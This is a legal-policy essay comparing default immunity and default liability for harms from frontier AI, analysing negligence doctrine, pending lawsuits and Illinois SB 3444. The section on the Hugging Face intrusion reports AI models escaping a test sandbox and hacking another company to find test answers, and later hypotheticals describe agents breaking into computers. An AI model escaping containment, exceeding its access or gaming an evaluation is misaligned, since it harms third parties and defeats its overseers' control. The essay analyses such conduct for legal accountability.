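# Default immunity or default liability for harms from frontier AI systems

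## The liability law that already applies to AI companies

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Statutes usually identify these frontier developers by their computing power, costs or revenue. A business or professional that uses a developer's model in its own product or work is a deployer. When a model causes harm, the injured person can try to sue the developer or the deployer. Legislatures, above all in the United States, are choosing between two starting points for those lawsuits. Under default immunity, the defendant is not liable unless the claim fits an exception listed in the statute. Under default liability, a defendant whose conduct meets the general test for liability must pay unless a listed defence or immunity applies.

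Either choice changes existing law. Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever wrongfully caused it, whether or not the two sides had a contract. Judges have made most of it case by case, and it applies to new technologies without a new statute, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A shield, meaning any statutory provision that removes or reduces liability that would otherwise exist, therefore takes a claim away from injured people. The value of that claim depends on some old doctrines and a few very recent cases.

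### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Lawyers split it into four elements, and the claimant must normally show that each is more likely than not:

- Duty: the defendant owed people like the claimant an obligation to take care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
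- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind for which courts award compensation.

The first element is a duty of care. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, so nobody needs an AI statute in order to sue. A contract can limit this duty but does not create it, so an injured third party who had no contract with the developer or deployer can also rely on it. Much the same holds in other common-law countries, such as the United Kingdom and Canada.

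Courts look at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice to decide whether a company breached its duty of care. Ignoring safety standards that competitors follow is good evidence of a breach, and violating a safety statute is stronger evidence. Complying with regulations is usually not enough to defeat a claim, unless the legislature has provided that it is.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused, whether or not it took reasonable care. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Frontier AI development might conceivably qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts rarely add new activities, and that they typically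 stop applying this branch to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. People often call it strict, but in practice it mixes strict rules with rules that closely resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Under one of its tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than a consumer could legitimately expect. The stricter rules exist partly because evidence of a defect's cause is hard for an injured person to get. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that an injured person can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process, and so is badly placed to find the cause. Someone hurt by a language model may have the same difficulty.

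On Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only one of the three that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. He writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence. Even if courts decided that software is a product, product liability would not cover every harm, because it applies to commercial sale or distribution. It would exclude harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and from many free public releases.

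### What courts had decided by late 2026

AI developers face many lawsuits, but courts have so far settled little of the law on their liability. A tracker cited in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The notable rulings so far deal with preliminary questions. They typically decide a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

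The most important ruling of this kind came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia alleged that the design of a role-play chatbot had led to her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida allowed claims for defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge did, because the allegations concerned specific design features. The defence-side article *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, published by Mondaq, says the question remains open. Even if the first reading is right, the ruling is one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones. A settlement sets no precedent,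 and it leaves undecided whether the chatbot was defective.

The largest group of pending claims is in San Francisco, where a state court has coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The motion for coordination described eight cases, of which five concerned deaths and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", and The National Law Review expects that description to decide whether ChatGPT is a product if the court accepts it. Neither the coordination order nor a federal ruling of 13 April 2026 bears on who is right. The federal ruling, described in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit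 claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, only let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself sue in federal court while the mother's estate sues in state court.

Developers also argue that a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people became gravely ill after trusting a mushroom guide and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Claimants respond by challenging design instead of content. That strategy worked against Meta and YouTube before a California jury, and the trial judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. But the case concerned social media, and Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal. In *Garcia* the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The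 argument from *Winter* seems strongest for a model that answers a factual question and weakest for an agent that breaks into a computer, and FIRE accepts that the different functions of AI may call for different treatment. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That claim is for defamation, a separate tort that protects reputation, and the ruling only requires Google to defend it.

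The law is just as unsettled on whether a developer is liable for what its users do. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which a third person's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have warned publicly about misuse for years, which makes it awkward for them to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. States have split over the liability of gun makers, and they could also split over that of AI developers.

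Two pending disputes show how much a developer's liability may depend on what it knew about a particular user. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By October 2026, it was also arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that an automated system at OpenAI flagged her stalker's account and shut it down, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company did nothing after she herself reported him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) excerpts the complaint. Her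 allegations are unproven, but if she can prove them, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that it could not have known.

### One case through the elements: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not work out which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI identified the intruders as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The law professor Gabriel Weil sets out the facts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (2026). OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the closed test environment and onto a machine connected to the internet.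 From there they hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

If a human employee had done this, OpenAI would be liable automatically, because employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Weil argues that this rule does not help here, since an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own. The federal hacking statute is also a poor fit, because it applies to whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. In August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court described a shopping agent as a tool and not a person under that statute, in a passage quoted by Techdirt. Perplexity could point to the shopper who had instructed the agent. OpenAI both built and used its agents, so it cannot point to a separate user, but no human at OpenAI appears to have decided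 to break in anywhere. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the incident arose in an evaluation, outside ordinary commercial deployment, so product liability looks no better, and negligence is the remaining basis for a claim.

**Causation** looks like the easiest element to prove. OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the intrusion, Hugging Face has the logs, and no outside criminal intervened. Hugging Face would still have to link the intrusion to a specific failure, for instance by showing that the normal safeguards or a tighter network would have stopped it.

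**Breach** is contested. Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the safeguards. Weil doubts that this would succeed, because testing a less constrained model has real benefits and OpenAI had taken other precautions: written rules forbidding such conduct, training meant to make the models follow them, and an isolated environment with very limited network access. Hugging Face could reply that a company that switches off one layer of protection has to be surer of the next, and that the next layer failed. No court has said what counts as reasonable care in containing a frontier model, so a claimant would have to establish the standard and then prove the breach, largely from documents that the developer holds. Hugging Face could start with OpenAI's blog post about the reduced safeguards, but few claimants will have similar evidence.

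**Duty** has two parts, and the first is foreseeability, which depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report, says the developers had not anticipated the escape. But two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had used almost the same case as an illustration. In their example, researchers assess a model's capabilities, the model writes a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. OpenAI was also running its test to find out how well the models could hack. It could at least plead the lack of precedent, but the law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that later defendants will not be able to.

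The second part of duty concerns the kind of loss, and it may be the weakest point in the claim. Hugging Face reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and a clean-up that may be costly. The company could claim for the investigation, replacing the credentials and staff time. Weil treats this as compensable harm and sees proof of fault as the main obstacle. But nobody was hurt and, according to public accounts, no equipment was destroyed, so a court might well class all of this as purely financial loss. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances. Hugging Face would need to show that its case fits one of them, or persuade the court that interference with its servers and data counts as property damage.

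Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at this time, so a court may never rule on these questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did sue OpenAI over the intrusion on 29 September. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and computer access statutes and seeks an injunction against future intrusions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Because the claim does not rest on negligence, even a win would not settle how the four elements of negligence apply.

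### Gaps in negligence, and proposals to fill them

The problem with financial loss extends well beyond Hugging Face, and Ramakrishnan calls it the remedial black-hole problem. Suppose a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. A human who did these things would be committing a wrong. Under present doctrine, however, the developer owes no duty in either case, because the first loss is financial and the second emotional. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care against releasing agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if the agents were legal persons. A court would have to read "releasing" slightly more broadly than usual to cover the Hugging Face agents, because OpenAI never released them.

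He suggests borrowing from product liability for proof of breach. A claimant who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful. He does not think such claimants usually lose under the present rule, since evidence of carelessness will tend to turn up in cases this egregious. But the cost of finding that evidence lowers the settlements they can get and may stop some from suing.

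Weil would go further and treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, so plaintiffs would not have to prove breach. He sees the intrusion as evidence for this view because OpenAI's precautions failed even though they were not obviously careless. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability may lead developers to hold back useful capabilities, because they would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit goes to other people. No court has adopted either proposal for AI.

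### Immunities, defences, caps, safe harbours and burdens of proof

Legislatures can change these rules in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a company loses $50 million because of an escaped AI agent, and a jury finds the evidence of the developer's carelessness exactly balanced. Under ordinary negligence law, the company recovers nothing because the claimant bears the burden of proof. If a statute shifts that burden to the developer, the company recovers the full $50 million on the same evidence.

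An immunity defeats the claim even when the claimant could prove every element. A judge can often apply it at the outset, before the claimant has seen any of the developer's internal documents. An affirmative defence lets the claim proceed and requires the developer to prove a further fact, such as that the claimant knowingly accepted the risk. If the evidence on that fact is evenly balanced, the defence fails. The distinction is imperfect, because a defendant claiming immunity may also have to prove that it belongs to the class the immunity protects.

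A liability cap limits the damages a defendant must pay. With a cap of $10 million, the company in the example could win on every issue and still bear $40 million of its own loss. A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets stated conditions, such as certification. That protection may be full immunity, a cap, or only a presumption of reasonable care that the claimant can rebut, so the same injured company could have very different claims under two bills that both include a "safe harbour".

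## What the default decides when a statute is silent

No legislature can list every harm that a frontier model might cause, so its statute also needs a rule for the harms its drafters left out. Suppose the drafters have agreed on a policy. They want a careless developer to pay for bodily injury, property damage and losses from fraud, but not for lost profits, damaged reputations or emotional distress. They could write this down in two ways:

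- **Immunity statute:** "A developer is not liable for harm from its AI model, except for bodily injury, property damage and losses from fraud that result from its negligence."
- **Liability statute:** "A developer is liable for harm from its AI model that results from its negligence, except for lost profits, damage to reputation and emotional distress."

Both sentences use negligence as the test, so only the default differs. They also lead to the same result for all six harms the drafters discussed. State tort claims acts, which govern lawsuits against state governments, exist in both forms.

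### Three harms under the two statutes

The first harm is on the drafters' list. A delivery robot controlled by the model runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg.

The drafters did not think of the second one. Thousands of people tell their AI agents to get them an appointment at an immigration office, and the agents book every slot for months. A man who has never used an AI agent cannot renew his work permit and loses his job. (No example of an unforeseen harm can be perfect, since somebody had to think of it.)

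In the third case, the parties dispute the category of harm. An agent deletes a small firm's only copy of its customer records. The firm calls this property damage, and the developer calls it lost profits.

When a statute does not specify who must prove an exception, whoever relies on the exception usually has to prove it. The table is based on that assumption.

| Harm | Statute | Who bears the loss | Who must prove what |
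|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg (listed) | Immunity | Developer, if negligent | Pedestrian proves negligence and bodily injury |
| Broken leg (listed) | Liability | Developer, if negligent | Pedestrian proves negligence and her injury |
| Lost work permit (unforeseen) | Immunity | The man, however careless the developer was | Nothing he could prove would help |
| Lost work permit (unforeseen) | Liability | Developer, if negligent | The man proves negligence and his loss |
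| Deleted records (disputed) | Immunity | The firm, unless it wins on both points | Firm proves negligence and shows that the records are property |
| Deleted records (disputed) | Liability | Developer, if negligent and unable to establish an exception | Firm proves negligence; developer shows that the loss is only lost profits |

### Four consequences of the choice

The two statutes differ most clearly in who bears the loss from unforeseen harms. Under the immunity statute, the man with the lost permit recovers nothing, even if the developer's own engineers had warned about the booking problem. The liability statute gives him a claim, but he still has to prove negligence. The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) opposed an Illinois chatbot bill that it described as imposing strict liability. It told legislators that AI outputs are impossible to fully predict and that "unlimited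 liability for unforeseeable harms" would lead to chaos. This objection is much weaker against a negligence rule, because a court would ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen, and by 2029 every developer may be discussing a harm that legislators missed in 2026.

The default also affects who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the firm says that the agent ruined its hard drive as well as the files, while the developer says the drive still worked. The drive is gone, and the remaining evidence is evenly balanced. The firm loses under the immunity statute because it has failed to prove property damage, but the developer must pay under the liability statute because it has failed to prove that only profits were lost.

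If the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what "property" means, the burden of proof does not help, and the court has to interpret the statute. Under one traditional maxim, a list excludes whatever is not on it, which would favour the developer under the immunity statute and the claimant under the liability statute. Elhauge (2008) points out in *Statutory Default Rules* that judges also have a counter-maxim, under which a list extends to unlisted cases that serve the same general purpose. Judges have no consistent rule for choosing between the two.

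Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, thinks that courts should choose the reading that minimises expected political dissatisfaction, which can favour a compromise. In his example, a statute has three plausible readings, and the legislature would have enacted the right-wing one with a probability of 40%, the left-wing one with 35% and the moderate one with 25%. If each step between the court's choice and the legislature's counts as one unit of dissatisfaction, the moderate reading has the lowest expected dissatisfaction, although it is the least likely to match what the legislature wanted. Its total is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the right-wing reading (0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) and 1.05 for the left-wing one. A court using this method might decide under either statute that "property" includes unique records but not files with a backup. The default would then matter less for disputed words than the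 table suggests.

Finally, the default determines who has to lobby for a change. Under the immunity statute, people who lost work permits would have to find each other and persuade legislators, and any new law would probably come too late for them. A few developers who already employ lobbyists would have to seek the change under the liability statute. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes AI-specific legislation as slow, at least at the federal level, so whichever side needs a new statute may wait a long time.

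Elhauge would sometimes let courts take this imbalance into account. If they cannot tell what the legislature wanted, they can choose the reading more likely to make it respond. He cites *Hamdan*, in which the Supreme Court read statutes in favour of Guantanamo detainees, who had almost no political influence. Congress predictably overrode the decision. By the same logic, a court unsure about an AI statute might rule against the developer, because the developer can get the legislature's attention. However, Elhauge's *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002) explicitly rejects a general rule of interpreting ambiguities against interest groups.

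### Penalty defaults: making the better-informed party disclose

Contract lawyers have a theory about where to set a default when one side knows more than the other. Most default rules in contract law copy what the parties would probably have wanted. If a contract does not specify a payment date, for instance, payment is due on delivery. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner observed that some rules seem to do the opposite, and they called these penalty defaults. A penalty default fills the gap in a way that at least one party dislikes, so that this party will reveal information to avoid it (Boardman 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*).

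Suppose a factory sends a broken part away by courier, and only the factory knows that it will lose $10,000 for each day of delay. If the courier is liable for every loss by default, the factory can pay the standard price and keep quiet. If the courier is liable for unusual losses only when it has agreed to be, the factory has to disclose the $10,000 and pay for a faster service or extra cover. This second rule is harsh on the factory because the factory has the information. The factory is also the party that would suffer the loss, so penalty defaults do not always favour claimants.

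Scholars dispute how much of contract law consists of penalty default rules. Eric Posner's "There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law" appeared in a 2006 symposium in the Florida State University Law Review, with a reply by Ayres arguing that such rules exist.

The developer of a frontier AI system usually has the test results and incident logs, and knows which safeguards it has switched off. Default immunity gives the developer what it wants before it has disclosed any of this. Default liability gives it a reason to go to the legislature or a regulator and argue for an exception. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) describes a similar arrangement in environmental law, where a harsh background rule applies unless a company gets approval for an alternative, which ideally has to protect the environment at least as well. A demanding safe harbour for AI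 developers could work in the same way. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) calls liability the "stick" and immunity the "carrot" for taking proactive steps, but the offer of immunity is a much weaker incentive for a developer that already has it.

#### How far the theory applies to strangers

The contract argument applies fairly directly between a developer and a deployer, who can negotiate a price that reflects the risk each takes on. But the man who lost his work permit never negotiated with anyone. The developer could not have disclosed the risk to him in particular, and he could not have asked for a discount or gone elsewhere. Because strangers like him cannot bargain around the default, it determines who pays unless a legislature or court changes the rule.

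The developer can still bargain with the state, but this is a poor substitute. In the courier example, the factory has to reveal the awkward fact to get the cover it needs, whereas a developer asking legislators for an exception can present only the evidence that helps its case. A legislature therefore gets useful disclosure only if it requires specified information in return for the exception, ideally information that others can check.

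The theory also assumes that one side knows something worth disclosing. For harms that nobody foresees, a better model may be what *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults* calls a delegation rule. If neither party to a contract has special knowledge of a future event, they can name a third party to fill the gap in the contract after the event happens. A negligence rule gives courts a similar role. At least for unforeseen harms, this seems a stronger argument for default liability than disclosure, because it does not depend on the developer knowing about the harms in advance.

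The evidence that penalty defaults work outside contracts is mixed. One of Karkkainen's examples is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed toxic chemicals. A business that claims its exposures are too small to need a warning has to prove it. Carl Cranor argues that this burden of proof and meaningful penalties make the law reasonably effective at reducing exposure. A Cato Institute article counters that there is no empirical evidence of better public health after more than 33 years, and a study by the same author found no sign that California's cancer rates had fallen relative to those in states without similar laws. Cancer rates also depend on smoking and many other factors, so this does not refute Cranor's narrower claim about exposure. Still, the evidence does not justify assuming that forcing companies to disclose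 risks will make people safer.

Liability can discourage companies from looking for risks. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that environmental laws fail to make companies assess the harm they may cause, and then penalise those that do by regulating them more. Negligence law has a similar problem, because an internal report predicting the harm is strong evidence for the claimant. Courts can partly correct for this by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

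An immunity that developers lose only by acting recklessly could make the problem worse. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that studied a danger and released the model anyway might lose protection it would have kept by never looking. Under Illinois' SB 3444, developers would be protected unless they caused the incident "intentionally or recklessly", according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Anat Lior told Fortune that intent involving AI will be very hard to prove.

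### Is it too early for liability?

A legislature could accept all of this and still think it should wait. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, made that case in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, June 2025). He accepts that tort law has adapted well to earlier technologies and that lawsuits like *Garcia* are warranted. But he thinks relying heavily on tort law to regulate AI may be premature, because norms are still forming, the technology is poorly understood, and judges without technical expertise could make pivotal decisions with unintended effects.

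Frazier thinks new state laws would not solve the problem. States may lack the expertise to enforce them, and there are too few qualified auditors. Terms like "unreasonable risk" have no settled meaning. Companies sell AI products nationwide and would have to follow dozens of different laws, which large labs can afford more easily than small ones. Companies might also concentrate on paperwork instead of safety. Frazier wants Congress to prevent this fragmentation. The House had just passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations when he wrote.

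Gabriel Weil replied eight days later in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He agrees that governments have limited expertise and that experts disagree about the risks, but draws the opposite conclusion. Regulators have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is and which precautions are worth their cost. Liability does not require anyone to settle that dispute first, because companies pay for injuries after they happen. Customers harmed by a product can switch to a competitor, but third parties have no such leverage. Without liability, they bear losses from a technology whose profits go to others. Weil concedes there is a case for federal liability rules, but he does not expect Congress to pass them soon and says a moratorium would leave "no accountability at all".

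Weil responds to the concern about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere and that strict liability contains no compliance rules that could vary. The second point goes too far, since states could still differ on whether to adopt strict liability. Frazier's complaint is also stronger against detailed safety rules than against a general duty of care that companies already face in every state.

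Much of the disagreement depends on what "waiting" means. If a legislature does nothing, developers remain subject to ordinary tort law. Frazier gives good reasons to hesitate before adding new duties, but to suspend existing ones, the legislature would have to pass a liability shield, which is also a major decision made while norms and knowledge are still forming. Weil's phrase "no accountability at all" seems right only if a moratorium blocks ordinary tort claims as well as AI-specific laws.

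#### The cost of being wrong

If a legislature enacts a liability shield based on Frazier's argument and he turns out to be wrong, injured people will bear losses that careful developers would have prevented. Repealing the shield later would probably help only people injured after the repeal. The mistake would also be hard to detect, because courts would dismiss claims before anyone examined the developer's documents. The dismissed cases would not produce the norms that Frazier wants to wait for, so those would have to come from industry standards or regulators.

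If Weil is wrong, developers may delay or withhold useful products, and some small companies may close. These losses are also hard to see, since people rarely miss products that were never released. But developers will notice the cost of liability and can ask for relief. A higher court can also correct a bad ruling, or a later court can confine it to its facts. By October 2026, sixteen months after Frazier's article, courts had mostly decided preliminary questions about AI developers, so the pivotal errors he feared had not yet happened.

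A mistake that costs more each year can cost less overall if it is easier to correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that mistaken immunity costs injured people $100 million a year and lasts ten years, as the proposed moratorium would have, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that mistaken liability costs the public $200 million a year, but developers persuade the legislature to repeal it after three years, for a total of $600 million. If liability instead cost $400 million a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, and immunity would be the less expensive mistake. Nobody has reliable figures for either policy. However, developers are better placed than future victims to get a mistake corrected, which favours keeping liability in place while the costs are uncertain. This does not show that legislatures should go further and adopt the strict liability that Weil prefers.

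### When the default matters little

The two statutes have similar effects if their exceptions are broad enough. An immunity statute with an exception for "any harm resulting from negligence" is almost the same as a negligence rule, apart from who has to prove the exception. A liability statute that exempts developers who follow their own published safety plans could be close to immunity in practice, because the developers write the plans.

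The default also makes little difference if the general test for liability excludes the claim. The man who lost his work permit could recover under the model liability statute because it covers almost every kind of harm. Under current negligence law, his claim would probably fail because his loss is purely financial.

Definitions can matter more than the default. In Illinois, defendants have historically limited or avoided product liability by disputing what counts as a product and who counts as a seller, according to Warnick (2026), in *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products*. The scope of a liability shield also depends on definitions. If a shield protects only developers whose models exceed a certain computing threshold, a company with a smaller model remains subject to ordinary tort law.

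## Bills that shield developers unless an exception applies

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 contained such a shield, but only for models above a computing or cost threshold. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. The federal RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would protect AI developers of any size when a licensed professional uses their product. Neither bill has become law. Both are short and worth reading in full, because some press summaries left out conditions that change the result.

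### The harms that SB 3444 covers

The Illinois bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. This definition will probably cover models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site relaying Wired's reporting. The European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. A company that spent $60 million on computing to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the European threshold but get no protection under the Illinois bill.

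The shield applies to "critical harms", which have to be very large: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, describes the shield mainly by these numbers. But the text also restricts how the harm comes about. It must happen in one of two ways:

- Somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
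- The model acts with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

All other harms stay under ordinary law, including some very large accidents. If a model recommends the wrong drug dose and doctors at forty hospitals follow it, 150 patients could die without any "critical harm", because doctors made the decisions. Ordinary law also covers smaller harms. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of autonomous crime the drafters had in mind, but nothing in the public accounts suggests a loss near $1 billion.

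The restriction has the odd effect of protecting developers most when their models behave worst. Suppose a model that runs a port without supervision ruins $2 billion of refrigerated goods. The developer can use the shield if the model hacked into the refrigeration system, but faces the full claim if it misread a temperature sensor, because that would rarely be a crime for a human.

### What a developer must do to keep the shield

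A developer loses the shield if it caused the critical harm "intentionally or recklessly". The shield still covers negligent conduct. It also covers product liability claims that require no proof of carelessness, because it is not limited to particular kinds of claim.

The wording may even protect some reckless conduct, because the recklessness has to relate to the critical harm itself. A developer that released an agent knowing it sometimes broke into computers could argue that it had ignored a risk of small intrusions but had never imagined a billion-dollar one. The bill also contains no rule on who has to prove recklessness. It lists the absence of recklessness alongside the other conditions the developer must meet, so claimants could argue that the developer must prove all of them. The developer would reply that recklessness is an exception, which the claimant must prove.

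The other conditions concern two documents that the developer must publish on its website. A safety and security protocol summarises, among other things:

- how the developer tests for critical harms, and whether outsiders help
- the thresholds at which it treats a model as a critical risk
- its mitigations and its cybersecurity
- how it will monitor a model after deployment

A transparency report, due when the model is released, summarises the test results and the steps taken in response. The developer may redact the protocol and the report to protect trade secrets, proprietary information and security, without having to justify the redactions to anyone. The bill also sets no minimum standard of safety, so a protocol with a very high threshold for danger and few commitments below that threshold would seem to qualify.

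The official synopsis mentions only publication, as does PPC Land's description of the condition, but the bill also requires the developer to have "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model. A company that skipped a promised test before launch would therefore lose the shield. Adherence after launch is not a condition, so a developer could drop its promised monitoring a week later and keep its protection, unless dropping it was reckless. As Munis notes, the bill has no enforcement mechanism. The only real sanction for ignoring the protocol is losing the shield, which matters only after a catastrophe.

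These timing rules are hard to apply to models that never reach the public. A developer cannot publish a report at the release of a model it is still testing, so a court could hold either that the shield is not yet available or that the report is not yet due. This question could arise in practice, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

#### Deemed compliance

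A developer whose safety protocol is substantially similar to the one in the bill can count as compliant in two other ways. It can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which underlies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Or it can sign an agreement with a US federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitate evaluations of matters such as cyber and biological risk, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The developer then certifies to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement exists.

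Neither alternative depends on how the model performs, so a developer would still be compliant even if the agency found its model alarming. Under the European alternative, the developer must agree to the requirements, but the bill does not say that it must also follow them.

A developer that uses either alternative is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which includes the condition about recklessness as well as the documents. Read literally, this wording might let a federal agreement protect even a reckless developer. A court would probably reject that reading, because it is strange to speak of "complying" with a condition about one's state of mind, but claimants would still have to win the argument.

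Two more provisions loosen the conditions. The document requirements do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This would help developers with incremental updates. A developer that complies with another state's substantially similar safety framework is also deemed to comply with the Illinois act.

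### A negligent $2 billion accident

Suppose a logistics company puts an AI agent built on a frontier model in charge of its computer network. While looking for a missing password, the agent breaks into suppliers' computers. The program it writes to do this spreads and wrecks equipment and stock at 400 factories, causing $2 billion of property damage. The model's developer had skipped a test that any careful competitor would have run. Its published protocol did not mention that test, and nobody at the developer knew that the model might behave this way.

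The factories have a good claim against the developer for $2 billion under ordinary negligence law, but none under SB 3444. The model is above the threshold, the damage exceeds $1 billion, and no human approved the break-in, which would have been a crime if a human had committed it. The developer was careless but not reckless, and it had published its documents and followed its protocol until the launch.

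The factories can still sue the logistics company, because the shield protects only developers. If that company was also careless and has $50 million in assets and insurance, the factories and their own insurers bear the other $1.95 billion. The logistics company probably could not recover any of its $50 million from the developer, which "shall not be held liable" for the harm.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much the result depends on the details. The last column assumes that the factories can prove every element of negligence.

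| Change to the facts | Does the shield apply? | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Nothing |
| The damage is $900 million | No, the harm is too small | $900 million |
| An employee of the logistics company reviewed and approved the break-in | Probably not, because a human intervened | $2 billion, perhaps shared with that company |
| The agent wrecked the stock through an innocent error | No, unless the same error would be a crime for a human | $2 billion |
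| The developer's engineers had seen this behaviour in tests and ignored the danger | Probably not, because this looks reckless | $2 billion |
| The skipped test was one that the protocol promised | No | $2 billion |
| The developer abandoned its promised monitoring after launch | Yes, unless that was reckless | Nothing |

A developer's liability therefore rises with the damage but falls to zero once the damage reaches $1 billion. A developer that caused $999 million of damage would owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage were $1 million greater. In court, claimants would have reason to understate the damage, while the developer's lawyers would try to show that its model had done more, or that injuries were "serious", which the bill doesn't define.

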